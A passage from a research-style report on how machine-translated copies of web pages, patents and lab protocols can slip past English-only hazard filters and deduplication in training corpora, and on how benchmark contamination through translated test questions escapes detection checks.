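Some sites automatically translate every page, whatever its subject. Common Crawl may be especially likely to find these translations, because its crawler follows links and translated pages often link to each other through a language menu. Thompson and colleagues mention this as a possible bias in their count. If the bias exists, a translation linked from the original page of a removed document would have a better than average chance of entering the corpus.

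So this study is weak evidence that a typical protocol has fewer translations than average, and it gives developers no figure to use as an estimate.

### What has changed since 2020

The crawls behind ccMatrix ran from December 2017 to February 2020, before people commonly used language models to translate. No one seems to have repeated the count on newer crawls, and the web may be quite different by now. In *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling*, Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues (2026) crawled the web in seven South Slavic languages in 2021 and 2022 and again in 2024. On average, 73% of the texts from the first round had no near-duplicate in the second.

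They also checked by hand the 250 sites that supplied the most text in some of these languages. Sites consisting mainly of machine-translated, machine-generated or badly garbled text accounted for 1% of all texts in the first round and 15% in the second. The researchers think text-generation tools probably caused the increase. They don't say how much of the 15% is translation. The two figures may not be fully comparable, because the first round covered only Slovenian and Croatian.

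For HPLT 3.0, which includes crawls up to 2025, native or fluent speakers of 23 languages read random documents and marked those that seemed unnatural. The label covered very obvious machine translation, as well as boilerplate and lists of search terms. The 95% confidence intervals for the share of documents marked unnatural were 0–1% in Catalan, 5–10% in Spanish, 10–21% in French, and 24–30% in Czech. The Czech figure is not very reliable, because one annotator marked 34% of the texts and another marked 1%.

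That disagreement may help explain why newer estimates are scarce. If fluent speakers can't agree on which pages sound unnatural, they are unlikely to recognize good translations by a recent language model. The argument from quality also works only while machines translate worse than people. Once they catch up, average quality should stop falling as the number of languages increases, even if machines do all the translating.

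In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, the best recent survey of machine-written text, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran AI detectors on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl and corrected for the detectors' errors. They estimate that in August 2026 about 24% of pages contained text that a language model had written or edited. The share was 32.8% for pages only in English and 17.0% for pages with no English. They do not count translations separately, and it is unclear how often their detectors would flag a page that a person wrote and a model translated. The lower figure for pages with no English therefore can't be read as an upper limit on machine translation, especially by older translation software.

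Developers have also begun to make translated copies themselves. Oepen and colleagues took about 100 billion tokens from the high-quality part of Nemotron-CC, an English web corpus, and 28 billion from the educational part of FineWeb. They translated both into 36 languages and published the results, about 3.3 trillion tokens, as training data. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) appears to describe the same Nemotron-CC translations, and reports that the sample contained roughly 155 million documents, drawn at random without selecting by topic.

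Unlike the content farms, these collections draw on English pages that a classifier rated highly, so they are more likely to include a clear explanation of a laboratory technique than six tips for boat owners. They also contain a copy of each sampled document in all 36 languages. If a developer filters its English data and then adds the published translations unfiltered, 36 translated copies of a document it removed could end up in its training data.

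The *MultiSynt/MT* translations are at least easy to trace, because they keep a stable link to their source documents. A developer could run an English hazard filter on the sources and delete every translation of the documents it flags.

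## Translated mirrors of Wikipedia, Stack Overflow and Reddit

A translated mirror is a website that republishes another site's pages in machine translation. The software copies everything, so a bread protocol can end up there in Spanish even if the mirror's owner has no interest in bread. People who copy whole websites often don't want users to know where each text came from, so their pages are harder to trace than translations published as training data, whose publishers want the sources known.

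Wikipedia's editors recorded one mirror whose operator machine-translated English articles into 16 languages, left out the references and kept moving the site to new domains.

A mirror like this can leave far more copies than an average rate of copying would suggest. Suppose a hazard filter that works only on English removes 100 Wikipedia articles about bread. If the mirror has every article in all 16 languages and half of its pages get into the crawl, 800 translated copies remain. At the invented rates used earlier (480 copies for every 10,000 removed documents), the same 100 articles would leave about five.

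The missing references also make the copies harder to detect. An English word list could have matched the references' untranslated titles, and a developer could have searched for those titles, because few unrelated pages cite the same forty works.

### Stack Overflow and its clones

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, had trouble with untranslated copies before translated ones appeared. Jeff Atwood, one of its founders, described the problem in *Trouble In the House of Google*, on the blog Coding Horror. In 2010 users began to complain that Google searches led them to sites that had republished Stack Overflow's pages with added advertisements. Sometimes the original page did not appear in the results. The copying was legal because everything on the site carries a Creative Commons licence that permits reuse, though the terms require a direct link to the original question.

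Those copies were in English, but by 2019 programmers were running into machine-translated ones. In October of that year, arosh (2019) began publishing *ublacklist-stackoverflow-translation*, a list of their domains for uBlacklist, a browser extension that hides chosen sites from Google's results. The list seems to have grown out of annoyance in Japan, since its instructions are in English and Japanese and link to a Japanese blog post from April 2019 about hiding question-and-answer sites in garbled Japanese. By April 2025, 948 users of the code-hosting site GitHub had starred the list and 59 had made their own copies of it. Its last recorded change was in February 2023. arosh also publishes a list for translated copies of GitHub.

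Another programmer wrote a script that sends readers from the translated clones back to the original page on Stack Overflow, so software can identify a translation's source for at least some clones. If a clone's owner obeys the licence, the page links to the original, and a developer could use that link to match the copy to a document their filter removed.

Programming answers are also easier to match than bread protocols, because altering the code in translation would break it. But ordinary near-duplicate detection makes poor use of this. Suppose an answer has 60 words of prose followed by 60 words of code, and its Spanish copy has the same code and the same amount of prose. Each version has 116 five-word shingles. They share the 56 that lie entirely within the code, so their similarity is 56/176, or 0.32. Even if someone compared pages across languages, MinHash with FineWeb2's settings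 would match such a pair about once in 680 tries. Searching for the code as an exact string would find the copy, along with every other page that quotes the code.

### Reddit translates its own pages

Reddit, a network of discussion forums, makes the translated copies itself. In 2024 its chief executive, Steve Huffman, told analysts that the company was "translating our entire corpus", most of it then in English, according to Slator, a news site for the translation industry. Reddit started with French and was rolling out machine translation in eight languages in February 2025. By its *Third Quarter 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), it had reached 30 languages, and it described translation as a major driver of its growth outside the United States. Medici List, a summary of company data, puts the number at 35 by the end of 2025.

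Reddit's translated pages have their own addresses, and search engines can index them. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ranking Reddit AI Translated Pages Too Well* (2025) shows that adding "tl=fr" to the address of an English thread gives the French version. The pages also carry hreflang tags, which tell Google where to find versions for other languages and countries. In *Global Growth Gone Wild*, Gabe found up to 31 of these tags on a single page in 2026, compared with 22 a year earlier.

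The total number of translated pages is much less clear. Gabe, a search marketing consultant, estimates that 5.2 million of them rank in Google's results in Spain and 1.6 million in South Korea. These estimates don't come from Reddit, and they leave out pages that don't rank. There is certainly enough text to translate, since Reddit (2026) counted 26 billion posts and comments in July.

If the hobbyist posts the bread protocol on Reddit, it may soon exist in about thirty languages without anyone deciding to copy that thread.

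### What happens when the English page disappears

Some sites translate a page only when someone requests it. For a French version, the server fetches the English text, runs it through translation software and returns the result. Other sites translate in advance and store the French page separately. Readers see no difference until the English page changes or disappears, because the stored translation doesn't automatically change with it.

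| What happens | Translation made on request | Stored translation |
|---|---|---|
| A developer filters the English page out of its corpus | Stays available | Stays available |
| The author corrects the English page | Includes the correction from then on | Keeps the old text until someone updates it |
| The publisher deletes the English page | Should disappear, as there is nothing left to translate | Stays until its own host deletes it |
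| A crawler visited before the deletion | Stays in the archive | Stays in the archive |

The two methods therefore differ only when something changes at the source, and a corpus filter changes nothing there.

Crawling also turns the first kind into the second. When a crawler requests the French address, the server makes the translation and the archive saves it. A page that existed only for the length of one visit can then sit in an archive for years. (A browser's built-in translation is different. It exists only on the reader's screen, so no crawler ever sees it.)

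Many systems probably fall between translating on request and translating everything in advance. Translation costs money, so a site that translates on request has good reason to store the result for the next visitor. That stored copy could outlast the English page by hours or years. Reddit's URLs suggest translation on request, while Huffman's remark about the entire corpus suggests translation in advance.

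No one seems to have documented what happens to the French version of a Reddit thread after its author deletes the English one. A researcher could easily test this by posting a harmless thread, waiting for the French page to appear, deleting the thread, and requesting the French address immediately and again a month later. The result would apply only to Reddit. The operator of the Wikipedia mirror probably stored the translated articles, in which case deleting an English article would not change the mirror.

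### Why blocking domains helps only in part

A developer could borrow the programmers' idea and drop every page whose address is on a list of known mirrors. This takes little compute and doesn't require knowing the language. It also removes a mirror's pages in all its languages, including those for which the developer has no hazard filter.

Mirrors change domains, so lists of them go out of date. A list last changed in February 2023 can't include a domain that a clone's owner registered the following month, and the Wikipedia mirror's operator changed domains repeatedly. Old entries are still useful to developers, though not to someone browsing today, because FineWeb2's older crawls may hold thousands of pages from a domain that has been dead for years. A developer should keep dead domains on the list, preferably with dates, since a new owner may have put something unrelated there.

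Such lists also depend on people noticing the mirrors. Many programmers search for Stack Overflow answers often, recognise bad copies quickly and know how to write a browser filter. A hobbyist's bread site has no such audience, and probably nobody would compile a list for the sites most likely to hold a specialised protocol.

Some translations are on sites that no developer would want to block, such as Wikipedia. Since 2014 Wikipedia has offered its editors a tool with built-in machine translation, and they have used it for over two million translations between its language editions. An editor publishes the result as an ordinary article in, say, the Spanish edition, where it stays even if editors of the English edition later delete the original.

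If a corpus keeps full addresses, a developer can filter out Reddit's translated pages by looking for "tl=" in the address, without blocking the whole domain and losing the original discussions. Removing that part leads to the English thread, so a developer that has filtered out a thread can also delete its translations without having to read them. On Reddit's earnings call of February 2026, Huffman described machine translation as AI-generated content and said that anything automated or generated on the site needs clear labels. Where the address is missing, a label in the text would help, provided that text extraction keeps it.

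Copies from a large, well-organised publisher may thus be the most numerous and the easiest to remove. Copies on small mirrors that don't link to the source are harder to remove.

### Google's rule and the dispute over Reddit

Mirrors depend on search traffic, so Google's rules affect how many people make them. According to GSQi, Gabe's company site, Google long objected to automatic translation but never quite banned it outright. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) introduced a policy against "scaled content abuse". One of its examples is mass-producing pages of little use to readers from scraped material, including through "obfuscation techniques" such as translating and synonymizing. Google warns that sites that break its spam policies may rank lower.

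Google uses the word "obfuscation" here, treating translation as another way to disguise copied text as new, much like swapping in synonyms. A developer has a similar problem when a translated copy gets past duplicate detection, though the mirror's operator may not be trying to disguise anything.

In spring 2025 Gabe showed Reddit's translated pages spreading through Google's results in several countries, and Search Engine Roundtable, a trade news site, argued that they could easily fall under this policy. Gabe also pointed out that Google had penalised other companies for mass translation with AI while Reddit's pages did very well. Months later Google replied with a general statement, published in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Softens Its Stance On Automated Translation Using AI*. Google would not discuss particular sites, but said its policies do not strictly define AI-translated content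 as spam and instead forbid producing large amounts of unoriginal content with little or no value to users.

On that reading the dispute is about value, since nobody doubts that Reddit generates the pages automatically and in bulk. Reddit has a decent case because it is translating its own forums rather than scraping someone else's, and a French reader may well benefit from a thread that was previously only in English. But that reader could also benefit from a good translation on a Stack Overflow clone, and the policy gives no measure of value that would separate the two.

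Google has also dropped its guidance on using robots.txt for translated pages, according to Swipe Insight's *Google Removes Robots.txt Guidance for Translated Pages in Documentation Update*. This could affect training data. A robots.txt file tells crawlers which parts of a site to stay out of. If a site owner uses it to block all crawlers from translated pages, those pages should stay out of Common Crawl as well as Google. With the guidance gone, fewer owners have a reason to block them.

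When asked in July 2026 about falling visits from search engines, Huffman said Reddit had seen a decline in its machine-translated content, which explained part of the volatility outside the United States. Reddit still uses translation in its app to give new users something to read. *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* (Rijo, 2026) reports, citing the company's letter to shareholders, that visits from search fell further in the third quarter and kept falling in October, though this decline is measured across all of Reddit's pages.

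Gabe reported more drops after Google's November update, with charts for Germany, Italy and Spain, and said the last few updates had "hammered" the translations (Schwartz 2026, *Reddit Continues To Decline*). None of this shows that Google has decided Reddit broke the rule, because Google's ranking updates change many things at once. Huffman also complained that Google's AI-written summaries had yet to do as much for websites as the old lists of links.

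A page with a lower ranking stays on the web, where any crawler that follows links can still reach it. Lower rankings may discourage people from making new translations over time, since they would attract less traffic.

### Are these pages in training data?

The translated mirrors are probably in FineWeb2, but this is not established. The Stack Overflow clones were online in 2019, well within the period FineWeb2 covers, and their owners wanted search engines to find them. Similar sites have ended up in other training corpora. The Yiddish pages that Katz and colleagues traced in mC4 came largely from sites with many machine-translated editions. Text quality rules may have removed the worst clones, and pages that are mostly code may have been excluded for other reasons.

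Reddit's translations are a weaker case. FineWeb2 stops in April 2024, when Reddit had only begun translating, starting with French, so that corpus can hold few of them at most. Corpora with newer crawls could hold more, but Reddit sells access to its data and has an interest in keeping out anyone who doesn't pay. Vargas (2026), in *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google*, reports that Reddit planned to test a login-only version of the site, partly to stop AI companies from scraping it, but not until the last quarter of 2026. If Reddit requires logins everywhere, later crawls will miss both the English threads and their translations.

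Google and OpenAI get Reddit's data through licensing agreements. Huffman said in July that the data is used both in training and in post-training, where it helps teach models how to talk. He did not say whether the licensed data includes translations. A company that has the English threads would have little use for machine translations, since it could make them itself. But a developer that filters the English threads and also crawls the public site should check the crawled pages for "tl=" before assuming that a removed thread is gone.

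## Patents and laboratory methods published in machine translation

Patent offices and scientific publishers translate technical documents so that specialists can read them, while mirror owners and Reddit translate pages to attract visitors. The technical documents are much closer than most forum threads to what a hazard filter is meant to catch. But most machine translation of patents seems to be into English rather than from it.

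### Patents in an English corpus

C4, the web corpus in which Blevins and Zettlemoyer found a small amount of non-English text, comes from a single Common Crawl snapshot from April 2019. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, 2021) counted its 156 billion tokens by website and found that Google's patent search site supplied more than any other.

That site accounts for only 90,671 of C4's 365 million documents, about one in 4,000, but patents are very long. *The Harvard USPTO Patent Dataset* (Suzgun, Melas-Kyriazi et al., 2022) contains 4.5 million US applications whose descriptions alone average 11,856 tokens, compared with about 430 for the average C4 document.

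| Patent office | Patents in C4 | Filing language |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 70,489 | English |
| Canada, Australia, United Kingdom | 3,146 | English |
| European Patent Office (EPO) | 4,583 | English, French or German |
| World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) | 2,154 | Various |
| Japan | 4,554 | Japanese |
| China | 2,283 | Chinese |
| South Korea | 1,554 | Korean |
| Germany, Taiwan, France, Mexico, Sweden | 1,197 | The local language |
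| 48 others | 711 | Various |

Google machine-translates patents that have no English version and indexes the translations so that people can search them with English keywords. The eight offices in the table that require filings in a language other than English supplied 9,588 of the patents, or 10.6%. Dodge and colleagues treat this share as an upper bound on translations, because many offices also let applicants submit a version in a second language. But the share seems to leave out the EPO and WIPO, which accept several languages. One of the paper's examples of a translated patent is a German application filed through WIPO, so the actual share of translations could be higher than 10.6%.

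For some of the older patents, software first turned the scanned pages into text, with the usual misspellings and missing words, and a translation program then worked from that text.

### An English filter reading translated English

These pages are in English, so an English-only filter processes them. C4 keeps a page only if a language classifier rates it at least 99% likely to be English, and the translated patents passed. It is unclear whether a word list or classifier built on ordinary English can identify their subject.

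The bread filter's word list included "crumb structure" and *Saccharomyces cerevisiae*. Japanese bakers call the crumb *naisō*, literally "inner phase". Software that translates the two parts of that word separately could produce a long English patent on crumb structure that never uses the phrase. The yeast's name should stay the same in translation, but in a scanned patent it may come out as "Saccharornyces", because "rn" looks like "m".

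The filter that O'Brien and colleagues built passes a page to its classifier once two listed terms appear, so longer documents are more likely to reach the classifier. If a patent contains ten different listed terms and each has an even chance of being lost, the chance that fewer than two survive is 11 in 1,024, or about 1%. For a short abstract with only three listed terms, it is 50%. These odds are invented, and they assume that terms are lost independently. A bad scan damages many terms at once, so the misses would be concentrated in the worst-scanned documents.

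After catching the English version, a developer that trains on several languages also has to look for the Japanese original, which may still be in the corpus. As with Reddit's translated threads, the developer can find the other version from the address, which on Google's patent site contains the patent's publication number and a language code. An invention patented in several countries has a different number in each, but patent offices group these publications into families. The EPO, for example, chose documents for bulk translation by looking for families with no member in English.

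### Patents in newer corpora

Developers now often add patents to training data on purpose, and the collections they describe are mostly American. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025) describes a collection of about 20 million applications. The training data in *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) includes the background sections of US patents, and *SciTBERT* (2026) uses the claims, descriptions, summaries and figure captions of US applications available in April 2026. The US patent office publishes in English, so these collections should contain little machine translation.

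Patents collected by web crawls are harder to count. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) lists google.com among the most frequent domains in Common Crawl in December 2025, but that domain includes many Google services besides patents. Nobody seems to have repeated the count of patents per patent office on a newer corpus.

The translations have changed since C4's snapshot. IFI CLAIMS, a company that supplies patent data to Google, finished replacing its English translations in July 2020. It translates the whole text of every non-English patent for which it has the full text. The EPO switched to neural translation in 2017 and then began retranslating its older collections, a project that had covered 46 million full-text patents by mid-2020.

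A corpus built from many snapshots may contain an old and a new English version of the same Japanese patent. *SciTBERT* points out that FineWeb removes duplicates only within each snapshot. Even a search across snapshots might miss the pair, because translations by two different programs might not share enough five-word shingles to match. A filter that catches the fluent version may therefore leave the clumsy one in the corpus.

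English patents also exist in other languages, partly because applicants seek protection in several countries. *A Large-Scale Dataset for Cross-Lingual Multi-Jurisdiction Patent Drafting* (2026) brings together Japanese and US texts derived from international applications. Patents are also translated by machine. Smyth (2012), in *Patent Translate*, reported the launch of an EPO service that translates between English and six other European languages, with plans to cover all 28 languages of the member states, plus Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Russian, by the end of 2014. The service appears to translate on request, so a crawl would capture a copy only if the crawler's visit triggered the translation.

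### Searching for chemical patents across languages

A developer that removes an English chemical patent may also need to find its versions in other languages. In *ChemCLIR-Bench*, Astaraki, Khodadad and colleagues (2026) tested how easily a similar search could be done. They work at McMaster University and BASF, a chemical company for which missing a foreign patent can be expensive.

The benchmark has 23,787 titles and abstracts from Google's patent data, in English, French, Spanish, German and Chinese, and 11,315 records from the EPO in English, German and French. A language model wrote 722 short questions, each answered by one patent. Eight multilingual embedding models ranked the documents for each question. The score is recall at ten, the share of correct documents that appear in the first ten results.

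| Embedding model | Google data, same language | Google data, other language | EPO data, same language | EPO data, other language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| embeddinggemma | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| bge-m3 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| LaBSE | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| e5-large-instruct | 0.73 | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.12 |

The model in the last row is the most worrying for anyone choosing a model, because it is among the best at finding a patent in the language of the question but nearly useless for finding the same patent in another language. Even embeddinggemma, the best overall, scored 0.69 on English questions with English documents but 0.18 when the documents were in German. Its users would have to read 121 results to find a version in another language for 80% of the questions, compared with 36 for a version in the same language. For 7% of questions, no version in another language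 appeared in the first thousand results.

A developer searching for translated copies of a removed patent would have an easier query, because it could use the whole document instead of a question of about a dozen words. But it would have to search billions of pages instead of tens of thousands.

Few texts in the benchmark are known to be machine translations. Astaraki and colleagues left out the machine-translated titles and abstracts, which Google keeps in a separate table, and professional translators translated the EPO's claims. Machine translations could be easier to find, because the embedding model behind ccMatrix gave machine output higher scores than human translations.

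### A methods journal in 14 languages

JoVE, the Journal of Visualized Experiments, films laboratory methods and publishes each video with a written protocol, which makes it the nearest real counterpart to the hobbyist's bread page. It started with its teaching material, announcing in a press release on Newswise that it planned to translate all its science education videos, beginning with Chinese, Japanese and French. In 2025 JoVE's language menu listed 14 languages, four more than a year before.

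The protocols are also machine-translated. The Spanish page for one article, about measuring the DNA that white blood cells release, has every step in Spanish but the abstract, most of the introduction, the materials list and the references in English. The German page for a 2022 video has a complete German transcript. Neither page is labelled as machine-translated, but no human translator would have produced the wording. JoVE's *Analysieren von Zellen und Proteinen* page mixes the languages differently, with German titles above English descriptions.

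Most JoVE videos require a subscription and about 10% are free, but the text is less restricted. On the Spanish page, the results and discussion break off with a request to log in, but a visitor without an account can read the whole protocol. A crawler could collect the protocol too, unless JoVE blocks crawlers by other means. It is not established whether Common Crawl holds these pages.

An English-only filter would check these mixed pages only if language identification labelled them English, and that label would depend on how much of each language the text extraction kept.

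### Publishers that label their translations

Other publishers tell readers that a text is machine-translated. EFSA, the European Union's food safety agency, states in Spanish that many pages on its site are machine translations and that the English version is the reference text. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, puts a similar notice on its Spanish technical documentation. Harvard Business Publishing has run a pilot in which readers click a link to get an article in Spanish. According to its *Preguntas frecuentes (español)*, the company does not intend to replace its professional translations.

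When a standard notice repeats the same sentence on every page, a developer can use an exact text search to find thousands of translated copies in a corpus, and the wording confirms that an English original exists. That search would miss JoVE's pages, but they keep their English reference lists, which the Wikipedia mirror's operator left out, so a developer could search for those instead.

### What translation does to a protocol

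The two JoVE pages show what can go wrong:

| On the page | Literal meaning | Evidently intended |
|---|---|---|
| "50 l / pocillo" | 50 litres per well | 50 microlitres per well |
| "precio neto estándar" | Standard net price | The NET standard, a reference sample |
| "Bohrlochplatten" | Borehole plates | Well plates, plastic trays with small wells |
| "Aufhängung" | Suspension, as on a car | Cells suspended in liquid |
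| "die alten Medien anstreben" | Strive for the old media | Aspirate (suck off) the old liquid |

The Spanish protocol writes microlitres as litres throughout, making those volumes a million times too large. In one step, 2 ml of liquid yields 200 portions of "10 l" each, which is possible only if each portion is 10 microlitres. The English list of materials on the same page still has the micro sign, so the translation step probably dropped it.

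The phrase "net price" comes from the abbreviation NETs, which stands for neutrophil extracellular traps, webs of DNA that certain white blood cells release to catch microbes. The Spanish page calls them NET in some places and TNE in others, and sometimes uses the Spanish adjective for a net amount. Machine translation also alters the names of organisations. When Smyth ran the EPO's announcement through German and French and back into English in 2012, the office's name came out as the EPA, its German initials.

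A biologist would recognize nearly all of these errors, such as an instruction to put 50 litres into a plastic tray, and a language model that has read many other protocols might too. Errors that leave a plausible sentence, such as a wrong temperature or a missing "not", are more worrying. Removing "not" from "do not cover the dough", for example, can leave the normal English instruction "cover the dough". The Spanish protocol seems to have kept its negations, including an instruction to draw off the white cells without taking any red ones.

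These changes also make the copy harder to match with its original. The bread sentence shared only numbers and units with its Spanish translation. Here "50 µl" has become "50 l", and 100,000 cells have become "100.000", as Spanish convention requires. A program that compares quantities across languages would have to undo both changes.

Publishers accept such errors because they expect readers who need precision to seek a better translation. When the EPO and its Chinese counterpart launched Chinese–English machine translation, an official said the output had "no legal value", according to Managing IP's *EPO and SIPO launch Chinese-English machine translation*. It was meant to help people decide which patents to have translated properly. Translating the whole collection by hand would have taken 16,000 working years at one patent a day. A language model in training gets only the rough translation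 and cannot request a better one.

It is unclear how often each kind of error occurs in protocols on the web, and nobody seems to have published separate rates for quantities, units, negations and names. The EPO reports that neural translation halved its error rate in 2017, but this doesn't show how common errors still were.

The best recent figures come from Astaraki and colleagues, who had GPT 5.5 translate 400 chemical patent abstracts into Chinese. A native speaker compared 40 of the translations with the English. They averaged 4.62 out of 5 for accuracy and 4.75 for fluency, but the reviewer rejected six of the 40 (15%). With so small a sample, the true rejection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 29%. The paper does not break the six down by type of error.

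Translation software has more chances to make a mistake in a full protocol than in an abstract. If a protocol were as long as ten abstracts, and each tenth had the same 15% chance of a flaw serious enough for rejection, about 80% of such protocols would contain at least one. They could still be useful, because a reviewer may reject a passage for one bad sentence even if the steps around it are correct.

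## Translated test questions that pass contamination checks

One of the four conditions for a translated copy to defeat an English-only filter is that the model can use in English what it learned from another language. The closest controlled tests of this condition come from research on benchmark contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data. Researchers train a model on translations of known English benchmark questions, then test it on the originals. The questions are harmless, and the change in score roughly measures how much of what the model learned from the translations it can use in English.

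### English scores after foreign copies

Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) seem to have given the first demonstration, in *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*. They used two models that were already multilingual, Llama 3 8B and Qwen1.5 7B, and three multiple-choice tests. MMLU has about 14,000 exam questions in subjects from biology to engineering, ARC-Challenge has about 2,600 reasoning questions, and MathQA has about 3,000 mathematics problems with mostly numerical answers.

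The researchers had Llama 3 translate each test into seven languages. They then gave each model further training on one test in one language, going through it 36 times, and did this for every combination, which produced 42 contaminated models. For comparison, they trained other models on the English questions themselves. All the models then took the tests in English, with these percentages of correct answers (Italian and Japanese left out for space):

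| Model and test | No copies | English copies | French | Spanish | German | Chinese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, MMLU | 63.8 | 98.0 | 79.2 | 80.6 | 65.3 | 71.1 | 68.1 |
| Llama 3, ARC | 60.8 | 91.6 | 74.9 | 73.3 | 61.2 | 56.2 | 46.2 |
| Llama 3, MathQA | 42.0 | 97.8 | 95.1 | 94.0 | 88.2 | 86.6 | 81.7 |
| Qwen1.5, MMLU | 60.1 | 97.9 | 76.1 | 77.5 | 73.2 | 67.9 | 62.0 |
| Qwen1.5, ARC | 64.2 | 97.0 | 69.4 | 63.7 | 61.2 | 84.0 | 52.6 |
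| Qwen1.5, MathQA | 39.0 | 95.6 | 90.4 | 89.5 | 89.2 | 79.8 | 77.2 |

Scores rose for 35 of the 42 models. All seven falls were on ARC, where Yao and colleagues suspect poor translations. The gains varied widely. For Llama 3 on MathQA, French copies produced 95% of the gain from the English questions. On MMLU, Spanish copies produced about half the gain from the English questions, and German copies produced 4%.

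Training on test questions translated into European languages generally raised English scores more than training on East Asian translations. On MMLU, the four European languages produced average gains of 12.4 points for Llama 3 and 15.4 for Qwen1.5, compared with 4.6 and 4.0 for Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Yao and colleagues suggest that European languages share more word pieces with English, or perhaps more similar concepts. Neither idea explains why the German translation raised Llama 3's MMLU score so little.

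It is less clear what the models had learned. MMLU asks for a letter from A to D, and most MathQA answers are numbers. These answers look the same in every language, so a model could link a question's subject to "C" or "24" without learning anything it could express in an English sentence. If so, these scores exaggerate how well a Spanish explanation would carry over into English. For a bread protocol, they would be better evidence that a model could give the oven temperature in English than that it could explain why the dough has to rest.

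### Checks that examine the finished model

Outsiders rarely have a model's training data, so several detection methods look for traces of memorised text in the model itself. Yao and colleagues tried three of these methods.

One contamination check tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to the questions in their published order than in a shuffled one, as it should if it has memorised the test file. The check flagged one of the 42 models trained on translations, with a p-value of 0.003. Among 42 clean models, at least one result that extreme would occur by chance about one time in eight. The check also missed four of the six models trained on the English questions.

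Another check hides one of the answer choices and asks the model to write it, and GPT-4o judges whether the meaning is right. No model succeeded more than 8.2% of the time, and the clean Llama 3 did best.

The last check gives the model the beginning of a question and tests whether it continues word for word. This works well on English copies. Llama 3 continued MMLU questions correctly 73% of the time after training on them, compared with 10% before. After training on translations, it did so only 2% to 5% of the time. A model that has learned a question in Spanish is unlikely to produce the English wording, and 41 of the 42 models scored lower on this check than the clean model they came from.

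Yao and colleagues proposed a different check, called choice confusion. They replaced the wrong answers to each question with right answers to other questions. This should make the test easier, because most of the new options are unrelated to the question. The clean Llama 3's score on MMLU rose from 63.8% to 90.1%. The score of the version trained on Spanish copies fell from 80.6% to 62.8%, presumably because it had learned all four options as right answers. In 41 of 42 cases, the contaminated model's score either fell or rose less than the clean model's.

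Public models have no clean copy to compare with. Using choice confusion, the researchers flagged Phi-2 as possibly contaminated because it gained only 1.2 points on the altered version of MMLU. But Phi-2 scored 23.8% on the original, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and a model that guesses on both versions would not gain anything either.

### Arabic copies in measured amounts

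Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) of the American University of Beirut fine-tuned four open models, with between one and seven billion parameters, in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*. They trained each model on English training data together with none, 10%, 50% or all of the test questions in Arabic. They used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters.

The table gives scores on the English MMLU questions. The last three columns show a consistency measure explained below.

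| Model | Score, no Arabic | 10% | 50% | 100% | Consistency, no Arabic | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 57.7% | 58.0% | 60.0% | 69.0% | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.3% | 56.0% | 56.2% | 58.1% | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.2% | 38.1% | 38.9% | 43.1% | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 22.0% | 24.4% | 26.1% | 28.4% | 0.27 | 0.72 | 0.85 |

All four models improved with every increase in Arabic training data, but remembered answers may not be the only reason. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that more Arabic also meant more training, and they had no comparison group trained on the same amount of unrelated Arabic. Memory alone doesn't explain Llama's results well. With a tenth of the questions in its training data, Llama could gain at most about 6.7 points by remembering all of them. It gained 4.9 points, then only 0.8 more from the next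 40% of the questions. Much of the first gain probably came from practice with the format. Memory explains Mistral's results better, since most of its gain came with the largest amount of Arabic.

The researchers then tried Min-K%++, a detection method based on the probabilities a model assigns to the words of a text, which should be unusually high for text it has trained on. The method's score is the chance that it ranks a question the model has seen above one it hasn't, so guessing scores 0.5. On MMLU it scored between 0.33 and 0.44, so it detected nothing. A second method, which shuffles the answers and checks whether the model has memorized their old positions, gave a strong signal only for Llama.

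Results were uneven on XQuAD, a test in which the model must find the answer in a given passage. Gemma, Llama and Qwen scored higher with all of the Arabic questions in training than with none. Mistral's score rose from 0.30 with none to 0.46 with 10% of the questions, but fell to 0.11 with all of them. Having seen a question before should matter less on this test because the passage contains the answer.

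Because English-only methods had failed, Abbas and colleagues asked each MMLU question in English, Arabic and French, with the answer choices shuffled, and counted how often a model gave the same answer in all three. If a model guessed independently each time, its answers would match in all three languages for 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 of the questions, or about 0.06. As the table shows, consistency rose well above the clean value in three of the models, but only slightly above it in Mistral, which had gained the most in English.

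High consistency can't prove that a model has seen the questions. A model that can answer them without having seen them would also give consistent answers across languages, and so would one that always picks B. With all of the Arabic questions, Gemma gave the same answer in three languages 85% of the time but got only 28% right in English. If the two measurements are comparable, it gave the same wrong answer in all three languages on more than half of the questions. That looks more like a preference for one answer position than memorization. Abbas and colleagues describe the measure as a diagnostic that can't establish what was in the training data.

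Detection methods also give conflicting results. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) reports that earlier checks based on matching text had flagged all seven models examined for contamination with Flores, a set of translated sentences for testing multilingual models. A newer method, which compares a model's performance on the original items and on paraphrases, found contamination in 1.2% of model-language combinations.

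### Where matching words still works

Unlike these researchers, a developer looking for copies of a removed document can search its own training data. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes the usual search, which looks for runs of eight tokens that also occur in a known text, and warns that this search will miss paraphrased or translated test questions.

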